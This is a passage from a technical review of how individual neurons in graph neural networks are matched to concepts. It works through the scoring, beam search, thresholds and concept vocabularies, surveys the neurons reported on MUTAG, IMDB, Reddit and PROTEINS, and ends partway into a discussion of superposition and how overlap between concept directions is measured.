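Xuanyuan and colleagues match neurons to concepts by search. For each neuron, a program scores simple concepts from a list by how well they match the neuron's activations, joins the best ones into longer formulas, and reports the formula with the highest score. The search does not change the network.

### The search step by step

For one neuron, the procedure is:

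1. Run every training graph through the network and record the neuron's activation at every node. All the values go into one long list, with an index showing which graph each node belongs to. For MUTAG, the list has about 3,400 entries.
2. Compute the mask of every base concept on the same nodes.
3. Try several thresholds for each base concept. At each one, compare the active nodes with the mask, and keep the best score.
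4. Keep the ten concepts with the highest scores.
5. Extend each of the ten by attaching another base concept, or the negation of one, with AND or OR. Score the new formulas in the same way.
6. Keep the ten best and repeat step 5 until the formulas reach the maximum length.

Steps 4 to 6 are a beam search that keeps only the ten best candidates in each round. Mu and Andreas used the same method, also keeping ten, for image and language networks.

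Formulas grow from left to right, as in "((A OR B) AND C)". The approximate nitro formula from the start of this report, "(oxygen AND next to a nitrogen) OR next to two oxygens", takes three rounds to build. It wrongly includes the carbon of a carboxylic acid, which a fourth round can remove by adding "AND NOT carbon".

### The match score

The score of concept $C$ for neuron $k$ is

$$\text{score}(C,k) = \max_{\tau}\ \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{G\in\mathcal{D}} \underbrace{\frac{|M_G \cap A_G^{\tau}|}{|M_G \cup A_G^{\tau}|}}_{\text{overlap}} \times \underbrace{\frac{\sum_{i\in M_G} h_i}{\sum_{i\in V_G} h_i}}_{\text{activation share}}$$

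Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of training graphs, $M_G$ contains the nodes of graph $G$ where the concept holds, $A_G^{\tau}$ contains the nodes where the activation is above the threshold $\tau$, and $h_i$ is the activation at node $i$. The overlap is the intersection over union, which is also used for image networks. The activation share is the fraction of the neuron's total activation that falls on nodes in $M_G$, so missing a strongly active node lowers it more than missing a weakly active one. Both quantities lie between 0 and 1 as long as no activation is negative, which a ReLU guarantees.

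The paper's equations need two corrections. Xuanyuan and colleagues put a minus sign in front of the product, so a perfect match scores −1, but they then select the concept with the largest value, which would be the worst match. They also report perfect scores of 1, so they must have meant the positive version. The second correction is to the numerator of the activation share, where they apply the thresholding function, which they define as returning values between 0 and 1. Taken literally, the fraction would divide a number of nodes by a sum of activations, and doubling every activation would halve it. The formula above instead uses the numerator they describe in the text, which is the total activation within the mask.

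### Scoring a neuron on nitrobenzene

Suppose a neuron's activation is 2.0 at the nitrogen of nitrobenzene, 1.0 at each oxygen, 0.5 at C1 (the carbon bonded to the nitrogen) and 0 at the other five carbons. The total activation is 4.5. With a threshold of 0.75, the active nodes are the three atoms of the nitro group.

| Concept | Mask | Overlap | Activation share | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| is nitrogen | N | 1/3 | 2/4.5 | 0.15 |
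| is oxygen | O1, O2 | 2/3 | 2/4.5 | 0.30 |
| next to a nitrogen | C1, O1, O2 | 2/4 | 2.5/4.5 | 0.28 |
| has a neighbour of degree 3 | C1, C2, C6, N, O1, O2 | 3/6 | 4.5/4.5 | 0.50 |
| is nitrogen or oxygen | N, O1, O2 | 3/3 | 4/4.5 | 0.89 |

The best base concept in this table, "has a neighbour of degree 3", does not refer to chemical elements. Its mask contains all of the activation but covers twice as many atoms as it should. Adding "AND NOT carbon" reduces the mask to the nitro group and raises the score to 0.89. "Is nitrogen or oxygen" and "not carbon" also score 0.89. All three formulas have identical masks on nitrobenzene, so telling them apart requires testing other molecules.

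### Graphs where the neuron is silent

Phenol, a six-carbon ring with an oxygen attached, should distinguish "is nitrogen or oxygen" from the more specific "(oxygen next to a nitrogen) or nitrogen". Suppose the neuron's value is 0 at all seven atoms. The mask of "is nitrogen or oxygen" contains phenol's oxygen, so the overlap is 0 and the molecule counts as a failure for that formula. The more specific formula matches the neuron because phenol has no nitrogen, so its mask is empty.

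The score should reward that agreement, but the formula gives 0/0 for both the overlap and the activation share. A program has to replace this with some number, since a single undefined value would spoil the whole average. Xuanyuan and colleagues give no rule for this case in their description of the method, and the choice changes the result. These are the averages over the two molecules:

| Score of a silent graph with an empty mask | Nitrogen or oxygen | (Oxygen next to a nitrogen) or nitrogen |
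|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.94 |
| none (left out of the average) | 0.44 | 0.89 |
| 0 | 0.44 | 0.44 |

Averaging therefore favours the more specific formula only if cases where neither the neuron nor the formula is active count as successes or are left out of the average. Adding a tiny constant to each denominator, a common way to avoid division by zero, produces the result in the last row.

Under that rule, a molecule can help to separate two formulas only if the neuron is active somewhere in it. Nitrophenol, for example, has both a nitro group and a hydroxyl oxygen. If the neuron ignores the hydroxyl oxygen and otherwise behaves as it does in nitrobenzene, the overlap for "is nitrogen or oxygen" drops to 3/4 and its score to 0.67, while the specific formula still scores 0.89. The zero rule also penalises detectors of rare concepts. If one molecule in ten contains chlorine, a perfect chlorine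 detector can't score above 0.1, because every molecule without chlorine scores 0. But if a graph scored 1 whenever the neuron and the concept were both absent, a neuron that is silent on every graph would match any concept that never occurs, such as "nitrogen AND oxygen".

Mu and Andreas largely avoid the problem by summing the intersections and the unions over the whole dataset, then dividing once. For nitrobenzene and phenol together, this gives "is nitrogen or oxygen" an overlap of 3/4 and the specific formula an overlap of 1, with no undefined terms. The drawback is that large graphs dominate the totals. A Reddit thread with a thousand users would count a hundred times as much as one with ten, whereas averaging gives them equal weight.

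### Choosing the threshold

The top-0.5% rule from the image work would not suit MUTAG because it would select only about 17 atoms. If each of the 188 molecules has at least one nitro group, there are at least 564 nitro atoms, so even a perfect nitro detector would have an overlap of at most about 0.03.

Xuanyuan and colleagues instead choose the threshold that gives the highest score for each concept. They describe their concepts as more interpretable than those found in image and language networks, and attribute this to the small number of layers in GNNs. But part of the difference may come from how they chose the thresholds, and part from the vocabulary they chose for each dataset, so comparing their scores with those from other fields requires care.

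The free threshold can also change which concept scores highest. In the nitrobenzene example, the mask of the formula "nitrogen or next to a nitrogen" is the nitro group plus C1. At a threshold of 0.75, this formula scores 3/4 × 1 = 0.75, below the 0.89 for "nitrogen or oxygen". At a threshold of 0.25, C1 is also active and the formula scores 1. The search would therefore return "nitrogen or next to a nitrogen" for this neuron, even though its response at C1 is only a quarter of its response at the nitrogen.

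The activation share includes all of the neuron's activation, however weak, so a concept can score 1 only if it covers every node where the neuron is above zero. The score therefore tends to be higher for a broad description of everything that activates the neuron than for a narrow description of what activates it most, which is the opposite of the top-0.5% rule.

For neurons that are exactly zero at most nodes, the broad description is also the right one. The neuron $\text{ReLU}(9-(1+d))$ from the previous section is positive only at nodes of degree 7 or less, and "NOT degree greater than 7" scores 1. The results are much worse for a neuron that outputs $1+d$. On nitrobenzene, its value is 4 at C1 and N, 3 at the other five carbons and 2 at the oxygens, 27 in total. "Degree greater than 2" can have a perfect overlap, but it scores only 8/27 = 0.30 because most of the activation is at other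 nodes. "Degree greater than 1" scores 23/27 = 0.85. On a graph where every node has at least two neighbours, "degree greater than 1" scores 1, provided the program tries a low enough threshold, so a neuron that measures degree precisely would be labelled with a property that all nodes share.

Combining concepts can also produce formulas that are true at every node, such as "degree greater than 1 OR NOT degree greater than 3". Any neuron that is positive at every node can match such a formula perfectly. A high score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what proportion of nodes the concept covers.

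The activation share used to rank concepts depends on activation strength, but the label leaves strength out. For example, the label "nitrogen or oxygen" doesn't show that the nitrogen counts twice as much as each oxygen.

*Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco, 2023) addressed this weakness for image networks. Its method clusters a neuron's non-zero activations into five ranges and searches for a separate formula for each range. One neuron responded to streets in every range, but in more specific settings as its activation rose. Another responded to windmills, closets and amusement parks in different ranges. The same approach would describe the neuron that outputs $1+d$ with bands such as "degree greater than 3 AND NOT degree greater than 7", which fit it much better than a single cut-off.

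Their results also show that low activations can score highly on uninformative labels. In the last layer of one image network, the average overlap was 0.27 for the lowest range and 0.09 for the highest, but 93% of the lowest ranges had labels such as "black OR blue OR grey", which the search also returned for untrained networks. Some activations below the top 0.5% may still be relevant. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods* (2024), which covers the same clustering method, reports that masking the activations in the clustered ranges changed predictions about as much as masking only the highest ones.

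### What the vocabulary can express

The search can only return formulas made of the base concepts that the researchers supply. Xuanyuan and colleagues chose simple properties that non-experts could understand, and wrote a separate list for each dataset.

| Dataset | Base concepts |
|---|---|
| MUTAG | the atom's element; its neighbours' elements, including several neighbours of the same element; degree exactly 1, 2, 3 or 4; having a neighbour of degree exactly 1, 2 or 3 |
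| PROTEINS | the node's type; its neighbours' types; the types found next to one of its neighbours |
| IMDB-Binary | degree greater than 1, 3, 5 and so on up to 99; at least 10 or 30 neighbours whose degree is greater than a number from 1 to 5 |
| Reddit-Binary | degree greater than 1, 4 and so on up to 99; at least 5, 10 or 30 neighbours whose degree is greater than 1 or 2; at least one neighbour of degree exactly 1, 2, 3, 4 or 10 |

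The PROTEINS list has no entry for degree, so a neuron in that network that responded to degree would be described in terms of node types. None of the lists describes anything more than two edges away, although three of the four networks have three layers.

The spacing of the degree limits in the concept list also affects the match. The IMDB list has only odd limits, so it lacks "degree greater than 6". The neuron $\text{ReLU}(1+d-7)$ is positive exactly at nodes of degree 7 or more. With a threshold of 1.5, its active nodes are those with degree greater than 7, and the score loses only the small activation of 1 at each node of degree 7. The search could easily report "greater than 7" with a score close to 1. If two neurons on IMDB have reported degree limits of 5 and 7, their real limits may differ by less or more than two.

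Mu and Andreas found a neuron in their image network whose formula was "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape". The pictures of these seemingly unrelated objects all show vertical rails. The dataset had no label for vertical rails, so the search combined labels for objects that have them. On MUTAG, a formula about carbon neighbours and degrees may likewise be a substitute for "in a ring".

*Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) later refined the method for image networks so that users can name any concept. A segmentation model draws the masks for these concepts, so no one has to label the images in advance. Graph researchers could add six-membered rings to their list of concepts without such a model, but the limits on ring detection described earlier would still apply to any match.

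### Longer formulas

Allowing longer formulas can't lower the best score, since the shorter ones remain available. But some of the improvement may come from having more ways to fit the same data, rather than from a better description of the neuron. Mu and Andreas saw little further gain beyond ten concepts in their image network. In their language network, the overlap was still rising past thirty, though readers would learn little from a formula that long.

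La Rosa and colleagues point out that longer formulas can raise the overlap artificially, and in their measurements longer labels fitted the active regions better without capturing more of what drives the neuron. The average overlap rose from 0.05 to 0.08 when they moved from single concepts to formulas of three concepts. They also hid everything in each image except the regions that the label describes, and compared the neuron's activations with the original ones. The similarity fell slightly, from 0.62 to 0.57, though it varied far more than this between neurons.

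They recommend reporting several measures side by side. Detection accuracy is the proportion of the concept's area where the neuron is active, and activation coverage is the proportion of the neuron's active area that lies inside the concept. For "nitrogen or oxygen" on nitrobenzene and phenol, the neuron is active at three of the four atoms in the concept's mask, so detection accuracy is 0.75. All three active atoms are in the mask, so activation coverage is 1. Together, the two values show that the concept is too broad, which a single match score can't do.

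### Formulas that beam search misses

The search can select a formula only if each of its shorter versions was among the ten best in its round. If a good description starts with two concepts that score poorly on their own, the search may discard them before adding the concept that makes them useful.

To find out how often beam search misses the best formula, La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons*, built the first search guaranteed to find the best formula of a given length. Their search computes an upper limit on the overlap that any extension of a formula could reach, and drops the formula only if that limit is below a score another formula is sure to reach. On a dataset with many overlapping concepts, beam search missed the best formula for 9%, 23% and 39% of the neurons in three image networks.

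The losses in score were small. In the network with the 39% figure, the average overlap for the affected neurons rose from 0.039 to 0.041. But in about three quarters of those cases, the two formulas contained different concepts. Quite different descriptions can evidently fit a neuron almost equally well, so a formula's top rank is a weaker reason to trust it than it might seem.

Some of the beam search's formulas also included conditions for cases that never occur in the dataset. One was "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room", which suggests that the neuron ignores ball pits in dining rooms, but the dataset has none. The optimal search returned "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit", which has the same score. It applies the exception only to flowers, which do appear in dining rooms in the dataset. The same can happen with molecules. The exception in "oxygen AND NOT next to two oxygens"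 has no effect unless some molecule in the dataset contains a chain of three oxygens.

These percentages come from images, but graph concepts overlap even more. Every atom in MUTAG has an element and a degree, so it belongs to at least two base concepts. La Rosa and Gilpin note that their algorithm slows down when few locations belong to only one concept, and MUTAG has no such atoms.

MUTAG, however, is small enough that a search can check every short formula. The list has fewer than thirty base concepts. If each position can hold any concept or its negation, joined by AND or OR, there are about 700,000 formulas of three concepts. Checking them all on 3,400 atoms takes about 2.4 billion comparisons for each threshold, which an ordinary computer can manage. La Rosa and Gilpin put the equivalent figure for Mu and Andreas's images at 280 trillion operations. For formulas of five concepts on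 MUTAG, the total rises to about 30 trillion comparisons per threshold, and a guided search becomes necessary again.

### Graph concept activation maps

To go with each formula, Xuanyuan and colleagues draw a graph concept activation map, a picture of one graph with its nodes and edges coloured by their importance for a class. The importance of node $i$ for neuron $k$ and class $y$ is

$$\eta_i = \frac{\partial \Phi(G)_y}{\partial n_k}\, h_i$$

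where $\Phi(G)_y$ is the class score and $n_k$ is the neuron's pooled value. The derivative measures how much the class score changes when the pooled value changes. In their networks, it is just the weight from the neuron to the class, and the importances of all the nodes add up to the neuron's contribution to the class score. The importance of an edge is the sum of the importances of its two ends.

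If the weight is 0.5, the nitrogen of nitrobenzene has an importance of 1.0, each oxygen 0.5 and C1 0.25, for a total contribution of 2.25. Each bond gets the sum of its two atoms' importances, which is 1.5 for each nitrogen–oxygen bond and 1.25 for the bond between nitrogen and C1. The two ring bonds at C1 get 0.25 each, although the carbons at their other ends have no activation. The edge colours therefore give no information beyond the node values, and they don't show which messages the network relied on.

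For each neuron, the map shows the training graph containing the node where the neuron activates most strongly. This makes the pattern easy to see, but the formula may describe a much wider range of activations. For a neuron that outputs $1+d$ on Reddit, the map would show the thread with the largest hub. A reader would naturally call the neuron a hub detector, even though the formula beside the map could be "degree greater than 1".

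## What have individual neurons been found to detect?

Most of what researchers know about single neurons in GNNs comes from four small networks that Xuanyuan and colleagues trained, one for each benchmark dataset. Each network has three 64-neuron layers, except the one for PROTEINS, which has two. They use GIN layers except on Reddit-Binary, where GCN layers made training more stable.

The activation maps show neurons in the last layer. The four networks have 256 such neurons in total, and Xuanyuan and colleagues describe twelve of them individually. A dash means they name no class.

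| Dataset | Neuron | What it appears to detect | Effect on the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| MUTAG | 50 | nitro groups | towards mutagenic |
| MUTAG | 0 | carbon rings | towards mutagenic |
| MUTAG | 22 | atoms in neither a carbon ring nor a nitro group | towards non-mutagenic |
| MUTAG | 28 | atoms other than fluorine and chlorine with exactly one carbon neighbour | – |
| IMDB-Binary | 21 | degree at most 7 | towards action |
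| IMDB-Binary | 12 | degree at most 5 | towards romance |
| IMDB-Binary | 7 | high degree | towards romance |
| Reddit-Binary | 51 | a few users who each reply to many others | towards question-and-answer |
| Reddit-Binary | 46 | users more than one step from a hub | against discussion |
| Reddit-Binary | 20 | degree above a limit | – |
| PROTEINS | 42 | neighbourhoods rich in type A and poor in type C | – |
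| PROTEINS | 12 | neighbourhoods rich in type C | – |

These are some of the clearest examples, and the typical neuron is harder to describe. When Xuanyuan and colleagues trained ten networks on each of two datasets, MUTAG and Reddit-Binary, more neurons had match scores near 0.5 than near 0 or 1. They consider a score of about 0.5 sufficient for a good explanation. That seems generous, since "has a neighbour of degree 3" scored 0.5 in the previous section's nitrobenzene example even though it covered twice as many atoms as the neuron did.

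### Nitro groups and rings in MUTAG

The concept list for MUTAG has no entry for "ring" or "nitro group", so people chose these names by interpreting formulas and pictures. "Nitro group" is easier to justify for neuron 50 than "ring" is for neuron 0, because message passing can identify nitro groups almost exactly but can't detect ring membership in general.

A three-layer network would fail to distinguish the middle carbon of heptane, a straight chain of seven carbons, from the carbons of cyclohexane, a ring of six, because it must give them all the same vector. The ends of the chain are three bonds from the middle, and at that distance the network has information about an atom's element but not its number of neighbours. If neuron 0 is active on the carbons of cyclohexane, it is equally active on the middle carbon of heptane.

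In most pictures of molecules from the MUTAG dataset, a neuron that responded to any carbon with at least two carbon neighbours could be mistaken for a ring detector. The molecules, which Debnath and colleagues collected in 1991, are aromatic and heteroaromatic nitro compounds, so a typical carbon in the dataset is a ring carbon.

The formula for neuron 28 describes atoms with exactly one carbon neighbour, written as "next to a carbon AND NOT next to two carbons". Two more conditions exclude fluorine and chlorine. Xuanyuan and colleagues present the neuron as a detector for certain atoms attached to carbon rings. The nitrogen of nitrobenzene also fits the formula, since its neighbours are one carbon and two oxygens. If the formula is accurate, the neuron is active in every nitro group attached to a ring, and its activation partly duplicates that of neuron 50.

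The ring neurons typically had much larger output weights than the nitro neurons, which makes sense because every molecule in the dataset has a nitro group.

### Degree limits in IMDB-Binary

Almost all the active neurons in the IMDB network respond to degree, and many have a perfect score of 1. For a formula that is true at some nodes and false at others, a score of 1 is strong evidence. If a neuron's real limit were 6 or 8, "degree at most 7" would either include inactive nodes or miss active ones, and the score would fall. But the neurons may only be passing on degrees that the network received as input.

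Neurons 21 and 12 have nearly the same description but favour opposite genres. Xuanyuan and colleagues suggest that the network separates the genres by small differences in the size of the communities around a popular actor. In these graphs, an actor who shared only one film with the others is linked to the rest of that film's cast, so a degree of 7 means a cast of eight.

Suppose each neuron's activation is 1 wherever its concept holds, and the two neurons have equal and opposite weights for the action score. After sum pooling, the pair adds the number of actors with degree 6 or 7 to that score. A star with two separate casts of eight has 14 co-actors of degree 7, which adds 14. A star with three casts of six has 15 co-actors of degree 5, who activate both neurons, so their contributions cancel out.

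Now suppose instead that the activations grow as the degree $d$ falls, as in the detectors built by hand earlier:

$$\text{ReLU}(8-d) - \text{ReLU}(6-d) = \begin{cases} 2 & d \le 6 \\ 1 & d = 7 \\ 0 & d \ge 8 \end{cases}$$

The two casts of eight still add 14, but the three casts of six now add 30, which reverses the order of the two graphs. The labels "at most 7" and "at most 5" are correct in both cases, so explaining what the pair does for the prediction requires the sizes of the activations as well as the labels.

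### Hubs, chains and protein neighbourhoods

Reddit threads usually have one or two users with very many replies. A neuron that detects high-degree nodes, such as neuron 20, fits question-and-answer threads, where the host receives many follow-up questions. But as with other GCN neurons, the threshold may apply to a node's degree relative to its neighbours' degrees rather than to its degree alone.

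Neuron 51 responds to a "few-to-many" pattern, in which a small number of experts each answer many people. One concept from the list, "at least five neighbours whose degree is greater than 1", comes close to describing this pattern. It applies to an expert whose questioners also talk to someone else, but not to a lone host whose questioners talk to nobody else.

The list has no good equivalent for neuron 46. It contains no concept for "next to a hub", so a formula can't directly express that a user is further away than that. The description must come largely from the pictures. It is still plausible, because GCN layers easily distinguish users next to a hub from users further away. With constant inputs, the first GCN layer's formula gives a user at the end of a chain, whose only neighbour has degree 2, the value $1/2 + 1/\sqrt{6} = 0.91$. A user whose only neighbour is a hub with 50 replies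 gets 0.60, and the hub itself gets 4.97. A GIN layer would give the first two users the same value.

Xuanyuan and colleagues suggest that this neuron counts against the discussion class because long chains are rare in discussions. The same few people often reply to each other repeatedly, and since nodes represent users rather than comments, a long exchange between two people becomes a single edge.

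*Subgraph Concept Networks* (2026) reports that a network designed around concepts from the start also found hubs in Reddit-Binary, in the form of the central node of a star. On Mutagenicity, another molecular dataset, it identified the hydrogen atoms of amino groups (NH₂). These concepts are not labels for single neurons, but the Reddit result suggests that the hub concept doesn't depend on one search method.

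The PROTEINS neurons seem to measure the make-up of a neighbourhood. Neuron 42 is active where many nodes have type A, one of the three structure types, and nodes of type C suppress it. A neuron that adds up A neighbours and subtracts C neighbours would behave this way. The search can't express "more A than C" and has to approximate it with conditions such as "next to two A's AND NOT next to a C", so even a simple neuron of this kind would have an imperfect score.

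### Several neurons for one concept

At least three neurons in the MUTAG network detect nitro groups, though their best formulas differ slightly. Xuanyuan and colleagues note that neurons with similar concepts can have very different activation sizes. They attribute the redundancy to training by gradient descent, which doesn't force neurons to behave differently from one another.

When several neurons detect the same structure, the role of any one of them is hard to interpret. For example, suppose three nitro detectors have pooled values of 1, 2 and 4 on nitrobenzene, and their weights for the mutagenic class are 0.6, 0.2 and −0.1. Their contributions are 0.6, 0.4 and −0.4, for a total of 0.6. Someone who looked only at the last neuron might conclude that nitro groups make a molecule less likely to be mutagenic. If the three values always keep the same proportions, the network could replace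 all three neurons with the first one and give the same predictions.

The slight differences between formulas could also matter. If one neuron covers the nitro group and another also covers the carbon attached to it, subtracting the first from the second isolates that carbon. Calling both "nitro detectors" would hide this difference, just as the label "low degree" would hide the difference between neurons 21 and 12 on IMDB.

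### Deeper layers

In image networks, researchers expect more abstract concepts to appear in later layers. To see whether GNNs behave similarly, Xuanyuan and colleagues trained three networks with ten message-passing layers on each of MUTAG and Reddit-Binary, and searched for concepts after every layer. The average match score fell with depth. The last layer usually scored lower than that of the shallow networks, and the deep networks were also less accurate.

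They suggest a link with over-smoothing, the tendency of node vectors to become more alike as more layers mix them. Partial smoothing could lower the scores by making nodes that have a property harder to distinguish from nodes that lack it. But complete smoothing should raise the scores, because a formula that is true everywhere would perfectly match a neuron with the same positive value at every node.

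The limited concept vocabulary may also explain the low scores. The base concepts describe nothing more than two edges away, while a neuron in the tenth layer can use information from atoms up to ten bonds away, which covers most of a MUTAG molecule. Such a neuron might respond to something simple, such as a second nitro group on the far side of the molecule, and still score badly because the listed concepts can't describe it. A fairer test would add longer-range concepts for deeper layers.

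In *Towards Semantic Understanding of GNN Layers embedding with Functional-Semantic Activation Mapping*, Raj and Mileo report that neurons specialise less in deeper networks. Their concepts are the output classes, such as "paper about reinforcement learning", rather than structural properties. They introduced the method in 2024 on Cora and CiteSeer, two citation networks with about 3,000 papers each. The later work adds PubMed (19,717 papers), two Amazon networks of products that people buy together (13,752 and 7,650 products), and Coauthor CS (18,333 computer scientists).

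Raj and Mileo trained GCNs with 32 neurons per layer to classify the nodes, and varied the number of layers. They then built a graph of the neurons, connecting two neurons if their activations rank the nodes in a similar order. They also linked each neuron to the classes for which it is active, and measured the similarity of two classes by the overlap between their sets of neurons. Finally, they calculated how strongly this similarity correlates, across pairs of classes, with the number of times the network confuses the two classes.

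| Layers | Amazon Photos: accuracy / correlation | Coauthor CS: accuracy / correlation | Amazon Computers: accuracy / correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% / 0.68 | 98% / 0.59 | 89% / 0.68 |
| 2 | 96% / 0.65 | 97% / 0.76 | 91% / 0.63 |
| 3 | 94% / 0.75 | 96% / 0.82 | 88% / 0.79 |
| 4 | 93% / 0.78 | 95% / 0.83 | 86% / 0.92 |

The correlation measures how well shared neurons predict mistakes, regardless of how many neurons the classes share. Its rise is therefore not a sign that classes share more neurons, although Raj and Mileo interpret it that way. Suppose three pairs of classes have overlaps of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 and cause 10, 20 and 30 mistakes. The correlation is 1. If the overlaps rise to 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 and the mistakes become 30, 10 and 20, the correlation drops to −0.5 even though the classes share far more neurons.

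Their grouping of classes by shared activations provides more relevant evidence. On Coauthor CS, the one-layer network has four groups of two to five fields each. With four layers, a single group contains eight fields, including machine learning, theory, robotics and programming languages. This fits a loss of specialisation, although the four-layer network separates artificial intelligence from all other fields, including machine learning.

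The paper's numbers are also hard to reconcile. It reports 98% accuracy for one layer on Coauthor CS, but a mistake rate of 5.2%. On Amazon Photos, the four-layer network has both the lowest accuracy and the fewest mistakes of the four networks. The drop in accuracy from one to four layers on that dataset was not statistically significant (p = 0.072). The evidence that depth makes GNN neurons less specialised is suggestive at best.

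### Larger molecular networks

Three layers of 64 neurons and a few hundred molecules are a narrow basis for conclusions about GNNs in general. Chemists now use much larger networks, some pretrained on very large collections of materials, but nobody seems to have catalogued their neurons in a comparable way. Researchers have mostly studied whole vectors rather than individual neurons.

*LatentFlow* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) groups molecules whose vectors are similar and draws how the groups split and merge across layers and over training. In one case study, the network Chemprop learned to predict how well small molecules dissolve in water. At the start of training, its groups largely separated aryl molecules, which are built around aromatic rings, from alkyl molecules, which are mostly chains. By epoch 19 the two types were thoroughly mixed, and the molecules lay along a gradient of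 solubility. One group contained small, simple molecules and another contained larger ones with halogens such as chlorine. A neuron catalogue made at a single point in training would not show such a change.

The other case study compared two versions of DimeNet, a network that uses the three-dimensional shapes of molecules, on predicting the selectivity of catalysts. One version used a single shape for each molecule, and the other used several. When Liu and colleagues searched for molecules with a phosphite group, they found that the first version put nearly all of them into one cluster, while the second spread them over several. The second version also had the lower prediction error, so a network whose clusters closely match a functional group doesn't necessarily predict better. These observations come from one chemist who also helped design the tool, and the clusters depend on the choice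 of clustering method.

The largest pretrained networks in this area are interatomic potentials, which predict energies and forces for many kinds of material. *Out-of-training properties in frozen interatomic potential embeddings are decodable* (2026) trains simple models to predict nine crystal properties from the layers of two such networks, ORB-v3 and UMA-S. *Representations from Pretrained Machine-Learning Interatomic Potentials as Coarse Coordinates for Material Generation* (2026) takes a similar approach to averaged vectors from another network, MACE. Chemical composition was easiest to recover, but the vectors also contained geometric information, even for materials made only of carbon. *Comparing the latent features of universal machine-learning interatomic potentials* (2025) also studies whole vectors rather than individual neurons, using four networks.

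*Interpreting GFlowNets for Drug Discovery* (2025) comes closer to studying individual neurons. It compresses the activations of 256 neurons in a molecular network into 128 new factors, most of them inactive for any given molecule, and compares each factor with chemical measures such as polarity. But each factor combines many of the original neurons.

Functional groups can be very easy to identify from an atom's whole vector. El-Samman, Husain and colleagues (2024), in *Global geometry of chemical graph neural network representations*, trained SchNet, a six-layer network with 128 neurons per layer, to predict the energies of 100,000 small molecules. They then used linear boundaries to sort the final vectors of the oxygen atoms in 10,000 other molecules by functional group, and misclassified fewer than five in 10,000 oxygens. Each boundary uses a weighted sum of the 128 coordinates, so alcohol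 oxygens can be perfectly separable from all the others even if no single neuron responds to alcohols.

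## Why do neurons often respond to several concepts at once?

A network can represent a concept as a direction, which is a weighted sum of neuron activations, such as the sum that picks out alcohol oxygens in SchNet. A neuron with a large weight in several concepts' directions responds to all of them and may match none of them well.

### Rotation and superposition

Suppose a layer has two neurons and two concepts to represent. If atoms in a nitro group get the vector (1, 0) and atoms in a ring get (0, 1), each neuron detects one concept perfectly. Rotating both vectors by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). The second neuron now has the same value for both kinds of atom. The two directions are still at right angles, so the next layer can recover each concept exactly with a weighted sum.

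In superposition, the directions for different concepts overlap, so a weighted sum that measures one concept also picks up some of another. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, use the word only if the directions overlap and some decoder can still recover the value of each concept. A neuron that responds to several concepts is therefore not enough to show superposition. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) lists rotation and accident as other reasons a neuron might do this. Shi and colleagues describe such an accident in networks with enough neurons for every feature, where random starting weights put several features on the same neuron and regularisation kept them there.

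The idea of superposition comes from *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), in which Nelson Elhage, Chris Olah and colleagues trained very small networks to store many features in few neurons. Superposition works best when the features rarely occur together. For example, two neurons can store carbon, nitrogen and oxygen as directions 120 degrees apart. A carbon atom's vector has a dot product of 1 with the carbon direction and −½ with each of the others. A ReLU sets the negative values to zero. Since every atom has exactly one element, the network can recover it without error.

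Message passing disrupts this arrangement because it adds the neighbours' vectors together. With hydrogens left out, the central carbon of acetamide has one carbon, one nitrogen and one oxygen neighbour. The three directions add up to zero, so a GIN layer with $\epsilon = 0$ passes only the atom's own vector to its MLP. The MLP receives the same input for the carbon of methane, which has no neighbours. Concepts that never occur together at one node often occur together among its neighbours, and the number of neurons stays fixed however many neighbours there are. Pertl and colleagues argue that this repeated mixing pushes GNNs towards superposition.

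### Measuring overlap

Pertl and colleagues measure how the directions of different concepts are arranged, whereas the earlier neuron study required a single neuron to match a concept. Han Xuanyuan is the first author of the earlier study and a joint first author of this one. The directions come from linear classifiers, or probes, for node-level concepts and mostly from class averages for graph-level ones.

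They stack the $k$ directions, scaled to length 1, as the rows of a matrix $C$. Its singular values $\sigma_i$ measure how much the set of directions extends along each of its main perpendicular axes. The first two measures are

$$\text{EffRank}(C) = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big), \quad p_i = \frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_j \sigma_j}, \qquad \text{SI} = \frac{k}{\text{EffRank}(C)}.$$

The effective rank estimates how many axes the directions span, and the Superposition Index (SI) is the number of concepts per axis. An SI of 1 means no concepts share an axis.

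The third measure, Welch-normalised overlap (WNO), uses the squared cosine of the angle between each pair of directions:

$$\text{WNO} = 1 - \frac{1/r - \overline{\cos^2}}{1/r - \mu^2}, \qquad \mu^2 = \max\Big(0, \frac{k-r}{r(k-1)}\Big).$$

Here $r$ is the effective rank rounded up, $\overline{\cos^2}$ is the average squared cosine over all pairs, $1/r$ is the average expected for random directions, and $\mu^2$ is the lowest possible average. A value of 0 means the least possible overlap, 1 means the overlap expected for random directions, and higher values mean more overlap than that.

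Four unit directions can form two identical pairs at right angles to each other. Both singular values are then $\sqrt{2}$, so the effective rank is 2 and the index is 4/2 = 2. Of the six possible pairings, the two identical ones have a squared cosine of 1 and the other four have 0, for an average of 1/3. The lowest possible average is also $(4-2)/(2 \times 3) = 1/3$, so the overlap is 0. Each concept has exactly the same direction as another, but only the index shows this, because an overlap of 0 looks ideal.

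| Four directions | Effective rank | SI | WNO | Identical pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at right angles | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Two identical pairs at right angles | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Evenly spaced in a plane, 45 degrees apart | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Three identical, one at right angles | 1.93 | 2.07 | 1 | 3 |

The overlap adds information in the last row, where moving a third concept onto an occupied axis raises it from 0 to 1 but barely changes the index. Even together, the two measures can't distinguish the second row from the third, where all four concepts have different directions. The general reason, given by Shi and colleagues, is that any arrangement spread equally over all its axes reaches the lowest average, whatever the individual angles. Finding identical directions therefore requires examining each pair of concepts.

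Rotation does not change any of these measures, so the two rotated concepts at the start of this section still have an index of 1 and an overlap of 0, even though both neurons respond to both concepts.

### Sixteen node types on a chain

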